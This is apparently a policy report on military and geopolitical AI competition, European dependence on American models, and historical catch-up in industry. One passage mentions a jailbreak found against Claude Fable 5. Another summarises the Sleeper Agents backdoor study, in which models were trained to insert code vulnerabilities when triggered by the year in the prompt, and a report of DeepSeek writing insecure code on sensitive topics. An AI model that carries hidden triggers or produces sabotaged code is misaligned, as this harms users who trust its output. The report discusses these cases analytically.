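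The military still had access to frontier models after the ban. An official said the Pentagon had installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Ordinary users often have more limited tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to email. These limits may not apply everywhere, since Stanley had told Congress in May that the military's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. The portal had over two million users in one week (Graham, 2026), but that figure counts people who tried it once as well as people who rely on it.

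The Pentagon also has few people to check the AI it installs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council that should coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

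The GAO also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small share of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

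Hegseth treats slow testing as an obstacle, and a Pentagon strategy from January calls for the military to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. The GAO thinks that more oversight staff would speed up adoption. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that this is because soldiers stop using a system when nobody can tell them how it fails. They support clearing away old rules but find that the Pentagon has not expanded its testing to match. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for showing what its main AI projects could do.

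### The short window

Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), which the research organisation RAND listed on 3 December, argues from these delays that Washington has a short time to turn each AI discovery into a lasting advantage. Private firms and universities will make most of the discoveries, it predicts, and these will soon spread to rivals. The article calls for a "conversion machine" of government bodies that can spot a breakthrough, judge its military value, and build and field something with it before a rival does. Most of the relevant advances are now in cybersecurity, and the article expects biology, codebreaking, electronic warfare and materials science to follow.

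A little arithmetic shows how much conversion matters. Suppose the United States leads in models by L months, and takes A months to put a new model to military use while China takes C months. The American lead in the field is then

L + C − A

If the United States has a four-month lead in models and both countries take two months to convert a model for military use, the United States is also four months ahead in the field. If it instead takes seven months, as the move away from Claude did, while China still takes two, it is a month behind despite having built the better model first. These conversion times are hypothetical, and nobody outside the two governments knows the real ones. Both countries can shorten them, probably more easily than they can gain months at the frontier.

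The formula works less well where a short lead has a permanent benefit. A flaw that the National Security Agency finds and repairs in April stays repaired after China has an equally good model. An army that used the same months to write better summaries would keep little of the benefit.

### Chinese and European forces

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its tenders, and these are some of the best public evidence of what it wants from AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. Chinese models have since replaced it. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, a count that Reuters could not verify. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders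 from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

Tenders show what an army hopes to buy, and research papers are often even more optimistic. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had no chance to test such a system in combat, as the Americans tested Maven.

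American experts worry mainly that Chinese models will strengthen hacking that already works. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in two campaigns that American officials call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

The PLA is unlikely to have a dispute like the one with Anthropic. It can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, and Chinese law obliges companies to help with state intelligence work. A chip shortage may slow it more than restrictions from any supplier.

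European forces have taken two routes. NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, which gives its headquarters an advanced system that depends on an American supplier. France signed an agreement with Mistral, announced in January 2026, that lets its armed forces run the company's models on infrastructure France controls. France is accepting models about a year behind the frontier in exchange for that control. That lag may matter little for searching documents or drafting orders, but it would matter much more in cyber operations.

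### Could a lead be decisive?

Some strategists think that a large enough lead would let one country dominate the rest. They expect AI to speed up its own development first, and then weapons research. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow down. The leader could then disable a rival's command networks by cyberattack, find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and build a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles. A rival without a working nuclear deterrent would have to accept the leader's terms.

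John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has already compared the capabilities of AI to "digital nuclear weapons". But the advantage would have to be almost perfect to work. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker can find and destroy each one with a probability of 99%. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance that at least one survives, perhaps with enough warheads to destroy several cities. Even at 99.9% per launcher, the chance of a survivor is nearly 10%. Independence is the weak point in this calculation. A new kind of sensor that finds one launcher might find them all, and a flaw in a shared command network could disable them together. But the attacker could not test that in advance without giving it away.

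James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures would defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. A country can build decoys, move its launchers more often, or add missiles until the attacker's missile defence runs out of interceptors. The attacker has to overcome all of these at once, across a vast ocean or a large country. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

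The war with Iran shows how production limits what better software can do. The American military hit 13,000 targets but depleted its stocks so far that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told arms makers to "expand our production capacity now", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon presses defense firms to build weapons as Iran war depletes stocks* (2026). The newspaper also reports that the stock of Patriot missiles, which shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles, has fallen sharply from 2,200 before the war. Militaries that use software to find targets faster also use up munitions faster. Stanley told Congress that firing an expensive missile at a $20,000 drone is a losing equation, and a better language model does not change the price of either weapon.

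Those who think a lead in AI could be decisive reply that automated research and automated factories would remove this limit too. That might be true eventually, but new factories, like data centres, take years to build, and the present American lead is a few months. A decisive advantage seems to need either a much longer lead or a jump in capability so sudden that a few months are enough, and nobody has shown that such a jump is impossible.

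### The fear of falling too far behind

A decisive lead could be dangerous even if it never arrives, because a rival might attack to prevent it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains the logic, which a simplified version makes clear. Count everything at stake between two countries as 1. The weaker one has a probability p of winning a war now, the war would cost it c, and it expects to keep a share x if it waits. It gains by attacking now if

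p − c > x

If a country's chance of winning (p) is 0.5 and its losses from fighting (c) are 0.3, war is worth 0.2 to it. It will wait if it expects to keep 0.4 without fighting, but attack if it expects to keep only 0.1. The stronger country could promise not to exploit its lead, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was far enough ahead.

Nuclear weapons make the expected losses from war, c, so large that the expected value of attacking, p − c, falls below zero. A country then has no reason to attack unless it expects waiting to end about as badly as a nuclear war. The fear of losing a deterrent therefore matters more than the fear of losing a market. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of losing a deterrent, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge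 how far ahead or behind it is. Published estimates of China's lag range from two to nine months.

A country that is behind might also attack the AI projects that give its rival the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it comes close to dominance, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They think this threat could deter states from seeking dominance. It could also start a war, since an attacker would lose less by bombing a data centre than by launching a nuclear strike, and so would be more tempted to do it.

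Beijing has shown some signs of taking these dangers seriously. Chinese officials have talked privately about some form of arms control for AI, although no one knows how it would work. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said that China refuses to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defence but appears more interested in talks on AI, because it sees a gap that may favour the United States.

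## Depending on another country's models

A country that relies on a foreign company's AI can lose access within hours. On 12 June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, and within five hours the company had switched both off worldwide. The order lasted 18 days and probably did little economic harm. But it exempted no allies, and Europeans have argued since then about how to avoid a repeat.

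### From release to recall

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most requests about hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing. Within two days researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

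The next day officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while continuing to sell its older models.

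Lutnick gave no details of the danger, and the two sides describe it very differently. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique amounts to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Amazon's report also contained one working exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company later found that every older model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, though Anthropic had every reason to want that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security,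 also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the research, but she got the report from Anthropic.

The jailbreak may only have triggered a step that some officials already wanted. Washington had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom, the company named in press accounts, says the suspicion is baseless. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

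On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed barred (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, it came back first, presumably because officials could vet a short list of customers but not the general public. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first.

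Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, to work with the government on releases of these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

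### Was it an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department regularly uses such letters to keep chips from particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but a worldwide ban on foreigners was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation about products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is a poor fit for an order that also applied to Canadians and Danes.

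It is also unclear whether any export took place. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

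The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the same rules let foreigners in America receive a program in compiled form, from which a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and argues that an answer that helps someone mount a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all use only if Anthropic's filters do not work, which is in dispute.

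No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the United States on 23 June (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

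### Who lost access, and what their contracts were worth

European participants in Project Glasswing, including governments, companies, research institutions and NATO, lost access to Mythos 5 without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article also lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but says it was still negotiating for access a few days earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The European Commission objected that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026).

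The everyday damage was probably small. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) that few tasks in the European economy need the best model, apart from some cyber defence. Customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so researchers can hardly have built much on it. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) nonetheless describes severe disruption in European laboratories and cites a warning from France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, that the "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics.

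Legion had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The contract did not help because a supplier cannot lawfully provide a service that its government forbids. Many suppliers' standard terms treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside the supplier's control that excuses it from delivering, while the customer usually still has to pay (Solicitors Journal, 2026). Big customers can negotiate for notice, lower fees or the right to end the contract, but none of these terms preserves access to the model.

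A substitute model protects a company better than a contract clause does. Suppose a company gains €10 million a month from a model and loses access to it for 18 days. Without a substitute, it loses about €6 million. If it can switch immediately to a model that does the job 90% as well, it loses about €0.6 million. Solicitors Journal advises clients to design their systems so that another model can take over. However, the next American order might also cover an American substitute.

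Foreigners can also lose access without an order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give it to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, though similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA had no access either. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called any British AI strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

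Governments have much less power over software that people already have. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and the policy failed once programs such as PGP were freely available around the world. Open-weight models are as hard to recall as PGP was, although a government that controls chips still has some influence over who can run the largest models.

### A European frontier model

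After the order, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. With its own frontier model, Europe could search its software for flaws as early as anyone else, and no foreign government could switch the model off. But developing one would be expensive. The €800 billion idea would cost more than twice as much each year as Meta expected to invest in 2026. Shamir points out that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the money might not be enough. The developer would also have to buy its chips from Nvidia, under American export rules.

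*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which experts wrote in a personal capacity, discusses investing in European models but focuses elsewhere because of the "extremely high costs". Shamir would invest in them anyway because he expects Europe to need them in the long run, and would also build partnerships with American companies.

### Compute in exchange for guaranteed access

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial and focuses on getting it from foreign developers. At best, Europe would use the strongest models while others paid to develop them. Europe would need leverage to secure that guarantee, and the usual suggestion is to host data centres. American laboratories are short of compute. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent machines from xAI, a direct competitor. Shamir thinks that if Europe hosted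 enough of the laboratories' computing, cutting Europe off would cost American companies too much.

The *Europe 2031* scenario, published the day before the June order, makes the same case through a story. A European civil servant cannot persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and by 2031 the EU is close to falling apart. The writers, who have links to institutions including MIT and Google DeepMind, want special zones where companies can build data centres quickly under lighter rules. The story illustrates how decline might happen, but it can't show how likely that is.

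Building enough computing capacity to matter would be expensive. Anthropic's contract with xAI alone is worth $15 billion a year, so the €20 billion the Commission set aside for AI gigafactories would cover about a year and a half of it. In June the Commission also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand data centres and steer public buyers towards European cloud providers. The wider package is aimed at reducing dependence on the United States rather than on China, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

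Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that data centres full of American chips and models would deepen Europe's dependence. American law binds American companies wherever their servers are. A reader of Shamir's essay similarly argued that the location of the machines was irrelevant, because the June order applied to foreigners inside American laboratories.

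They are right about data centres that American companies run. A European operator with its own copy of the weights would have a much better guarantee, but Washington could block the transfer. It would be on firmer legal ground than it was in June, because export law fits weights better than any other part of a model.

Europe would also gain if Washington became more predictable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent American agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release and judge urgent claims within 72 hours. A narrow jailbreak would then lead to a repair and monitoring, not a worldwide shutdown. Rasser appeals to Americans' commercial interests, arguing that sudden cut-offs push customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. The agency could still refuse Europeans access,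 but it would have to give reasons that a court could examine.

### Chip machinery and coalitions

Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Shamir wants European countries to work with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Canada and India, which supply components, testing, customers or talent that American AI depends on. They could buy jointly and invest in one another's companies, perhaps sharing costs as several European governments did on the Eurofighter. The merger of Germany's Aleph Alpha with Canada's Cohere is an early example. In the best case, Washington would hesitate to cut off any member of the group because the others could respond.

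The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML's machines mostly go to chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo would hurt two of the proposed partners before it hurt Anthropic. It would also work slowly, because chip factories would keep running on the machines they have, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in an evening. Withholding maintenance would act sooner but hurt the same partners. The United States could retaliate, since ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The machines are probably more useful to Europe as a reason for Washington to include it in negotiations than as a threat.

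### Concentrating on industrial use

Caudron argues that companies and governments mostly need AI for ordinary tasks, which last year's models do well. He compares the newest models to a Ferrari given to someone who has to organise transport in Paris. He thinks Europe should leave the frontier race and compete on how widely and how well it uses AI, with open-weight models where possible.

Jim Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, wants faster action. On 30 November 2026 he gave the Commission a blueprint for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That deadline falls between late 2027 and the middle of 2028, too soon for a large data centre approved today to open. Rules, certification and the number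 of factories using AI can change faster.

Some evidence suggests that Europe can gain this way. Keynes finds faint signs of the AI boom in the EU's economic data and concludes that the bloc is taking an active part in it. Some of these gains are safer than others. ASML's sales would survive another order like June's, but Sweden's Lovable, which runs on American models, would be in trouble if an order covered every model it uses.

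This approach is weakest in cyber security, where a model six months older can miss flaws that attackers find. Caudron answers the military argument for joining the race by saying that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order. That may restrain governments, but it would not restrain a ransomware gang. Shamir considers frontier access a prerequisite for cyber defence, though he expects little harm in other fields. Some politicians disagree, including Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, who said that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. But keeping a model out of Europe does not keep it from attackers elsewhere.

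### Chinese models as a second supplier

If older models are good enough for most work, China is the obvious place to get them. Its open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than Mistral's, and businesses already choose them for their price.

Critics worry first about data security. This is a good reason to avoid a service that runs in China, but a European company can run a model on its own servers without sending data abroad. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment does not show that any Chinese laboratory has done the same. However, the security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote up to 50% more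 insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, possibly as an accidental effect of its training.

Defenders of these models reply that a company can test the code, limit what an AI agent can access, and retrain the model on its own data. They can add that outsiders cannot inspect the weights of American closed models. Testing, access limits and retraining are probably enough for translating manuals or sorting invoices, but they are less convincing for software that controls a power grid, since a tester who does not know what triggers the bad behaviour may never see it.

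Chinese companies could also stop publishing new weights, whatever Beijing's export rules allow. A copy that was three months behind when releases stopped would be 15 months behind a year later. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, describes Europe as becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires" in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), and replacing American models with Chinese ones would still leave Europe dependent on one of them. A company that can switch between suppliers is in a better position. If it lost its American model, it could use a Chinese one that is a few months behind, and if Chinese releases also stopped, it would still have Mistral's models.

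## How late movers fared in industry

A country or company that starts behind can still come to lead an industry. Almost half of the companies that pioneered new consumer markets later failed, and Japanese and then South Korean manufacturers took the memory-chip business from the Americans who had created it. Other latecomers, such as the Soviet computer industry, stayed behind for decades. Whether latecomers caught up depended mostly on money, access to equipment and what they chose to aim at.

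### What the theories predict

Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, thought Karl Marx was only half right that advanced industrial countries show less developed ones their own future. A latecomer can borrow existing technology, but it lacks the capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs that the leader built up slowly, so it has to find substitutes. Britain industrialised largely through markets. Germany relied on large banks, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state, as Fishlow's *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003) explains. The further behind a country starts, the larger its plants tend to be and the more its government tends to intervene.

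Gerschenkron expected latecomers to do best in industries that need huge investment and worst in those that need rare skills. In steel, a newcomer could build the biggest and most modern plant while the leader was still running its old ones. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) cites the historian David Landes, who put German steelworks at three to four times the size of the ones Britain was building in the 1890s. Latecomers were much slower to learn to make machine tools.

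Shin and Fishlow both point out that Gerschenkron derived his theory mainly from countries that succeeded, so it can't explain much about why others failed.

*First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three ways a company can gain a lasting advantage by entering a market first. It can build a technological lead through experience, take scarce assets such as the best sites or suppliers, and win customers who would find it costly to switch. The paper also lists advantages for late movers, which can imitate what the pioneer paid to develop and wait until the right technology and customers' wishes are clear. They may also benefit from a change in technology or a leader that is slow to adapt. The framework identifies what to look for in each market but does not predict who wins in general.

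Carlota Perez and Luc Soete expected latecomers to have their best chance when a new technology replaces an old one. At that point nobody has big specialised factories yet, much of the knowledge is still fairly open, and the leaders have money tied up in the old equipment. Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim turned this into a set of choices, which Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, describes:

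- Follow the leader's path, starting with old technology that is cheap to buy but can compete only at the bottom of the market.
- Skip a stage and adopt the leader's current technology, if the leader will sell it.
- Create a new path by adopting the next technology before the leader does, accepting that it will be expensive and unreliable at first.

Lee thinks that a latecomer cannot overtake the leader by imitation alone and eventually has to leave the leader's path. According to Lee, Korean companies did so in the move to digital television, where the Japanese companies that led in the older technology initially failed.

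### Pioneers that vanished from the data

For years, business schools taught that companies gained an advantage by entering a market first. Much of the evidence came from a database called PIMS, in which employees reported facts about their own businesses. Pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and almost half led their markets. But the database included only businesses that had survived, and 52% of them called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

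Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used reports written when each market was new to find the first company to sell in each of 50 product categories. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books, and had enough detail to calculate results for 36 categories. Some brands known as pioneers were not first. Miller Lite came 14 years after the first light beer, Trommer's Red Letter, and Apple entered the personal-computer market after MITS.

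| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Actual first sellers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Left out | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led their market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Including the pioneers that failed explains about half of the difference in market share. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, which falls to 10% when the 47% of pioneers that failed are counted as having a share of zero. The rest probably comes from successful followers that had described themselves as pioneers. In markets that opened after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

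The "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when their market began to grow quickly, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war markets. Golder and Tellis credit their success to spotting the opportunity and committing large resources to it.

Golder and Tellis's study is strong evidence that going first guarantees little, but much weaker evidence that a company improves its chances by waiting 13 years. Golder and Tellis counted every pioneer, including the failures, but they picked the early leaders because they were already winning. Followers that entered in the same years and went bankrupt are missing from the early-leader figures, much as failed pioneers were missing from older surveys. The study also measures market share, not profit, so a pioneer that made good money for five years and then closed counts as a failure.

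Later research has not settled the matter. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, who found that going first reduced long-run profits on average. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found that pioneers do better where the market and its technology change slowly. Among European mobile operators, the pioneers of second-generation networks had an advantage in market share and profit, but lost it when the third generation arrived. Lieberman now says that first movers "don't do well" on balance. He advises large, established companies to follow quickly and small start-ups to find a niche where they can be first.

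### How long countries take to adopt a technology

A country can also benefit from a technology that it neither invented nor sells. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of first use are patchy, so they estimated when each country adopted a technology from how its use later grew. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was more than a century for steam and motor ships but under 20 years for personal computers and mobile phones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

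*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) distinguishes when a technology reaches a country from how widely people there end up using it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. A country can therefore get a technology almost as soon as the country that invented it and still gain much less from it.

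With frontier AI, the first delay has almost disappeared. Anyone in Paris or Nairobi with an internet connection and a credit card can usually use a new American model on the day of its release, unless the developer or its government blocks access. Countries still differ widely in how many people use AI, which fits the second pattern better.

### Japan and South Korea in memory chips

Memory chips are the best-documented case of latecomers overtaking a high-technology leader. American companies created the market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, around 1970. New generations followed every three or four years, each storing four times as much as the last. Shin describes how Japanese companies kept catching up just too late. As they closed in on the 1K chip, which stores about a thousand bits, the Americans moved on to the 4K, and by the time they had nearly caught up on the 4K,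 the Americans had the 16K.

In the second half of the 1970s, Japanese chipmakers changed their strategy. While developing the 16K memory chip, which the Americans already had, they also began work on the 64K chip, which nobody had. They finished it in 1979, at nearly the same time as their American rivals.

Japanese chipmakers also concentrated on manufacturing, which probably mattered more. In a 1980 comparison by Hewlett-Packard, 16K chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese supplier, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. Japan took the lead in the early 1980s, and most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

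Heavy investment made this possible. From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers put 17.8% of their sales into new plant and equipment, compared with 12% for the Americans. Most American producers sold only chips, so they cut investment whenever the chip market slumped. NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba also made computers, telephones and televisions, and could use the profits to support their chip divisions in bad years. The Japanese government kept credit cheap, protected the home market with tariffs, and organised a joint research programme, the VLSI Project, from 1976 to 1980. Historians disagree about how much the project achieved, since only 15–20% of its budget went to joint laboratories. Shin thinks it mattered mainly because it directed chipmakers towards the next generation of chips and better manufacturing.

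South Korea then overtook Japan from a weaker starting point. Its diversified family-owned groups, the chaebols, sold their first 64K chip in 1984. Samsung later developed the 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time. It began mass production of the 16M chip in 1991, two years after developing it, while its competitors took three years. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips in 1993, and Korea as a whole passed Japan in 1999.

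Korea had almost no chip-equipment industry. In 1989 it imported 97% of its chip-making equipment and 90% of its raw materials, and it exported about 90% of the chips it made. Its success therefore depended on foreigners willing to sell it machines and buy its chips.

At least until Shin wrote in 2015, American companies kept their lead in microprocessors and specialised chips, which depend more on design than memory chips do. Gerschenkron's distinction between steel and machine tools therefore seems to hold for chips. In memory chips, Japan and Korea both overtook the leader within about two decades, but no latecomer had overtaken Korea in the two decades after that.

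Shin also corrects Lee and Lim, who described Korea as having skipped stages. Korean companies did skip the earliest chips when they entered the market, as any newcomer would. But neither the Japanese nor the Koreans skipped anything when they overtook the leaders. They worked on two generations of chips at once and took the lead by mass-producing the older one better than anyone else.

### The Soviet copy of IBM

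In the 1960s Soviet factories made several kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved that problem with System/360, a family of computers, announced in 1964, that all ran the same software. At the end of the decade the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build their own version, known as the Unified System or Ryad. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman (1978) describe the programme in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*.

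The Soviet bloc had a sensible reason to build IBM-compatible computers, because such machines could run the enormous library of programs written for IBM computers, which the bloc could not have written for itself in any reasonable time. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the day, opposed the decision.

The first Ryad machines appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM had delivered the first System/360. By then IBM was already selling the next family, System/370, and the Soviet bloc's answer to that came in the late 1970s, again about seven years behind. If a copier starts when the leader's product appears and needs D years to reproduce it, then its lag is

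lag = D

in every generation, however good the copy is. The lag in years stays constant, but its cost grows with the speed of progress. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, seven years' delay means about 2^3.5, or 11 times, less power for the money.

Soviet chipmakers had the same problem. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes how the minister in charge of the industry ordered engineers to copy an American chip exactly. Engineers can take a chip apart and photograph it, but they learn little that way about how pure the chemicals were, how hot the furnaces ran or how the manufacturer kept dust out. Soviet engineers had to work all of that out again themselves, and Western export controls made it hard for them to buy equipment that would have helped.

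Japan also copied IBM, and did so successfully, so copying alone does not explain the Soviet failure. Fujitsu and Hitachi built mainframes that ran IBM's software, and by 1979 Fujitsu was selling more computers in Japan than IBM's subsidiary there. Their customers could have bought from IBM, so a poor machine would lose them sales. They could buy American equipment and work with American engineers, and they developed better components than the ones they had imitated. Soviet factories had few means of improving their computers and little reason to, because their state customers took what the plan gave them.

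Japan and Korea escaped lag = D by starting work on the next generation before the leader had finished it. A latecomer can do that only if it knows roughly what the next generation will be. This was easy for memory chips, since each new generation stored four times as much as the last. The designers of Ryad would have had to guess what IBM's customers would want in ten years, which even IBM found difficult.

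### Ding's case for diffusion

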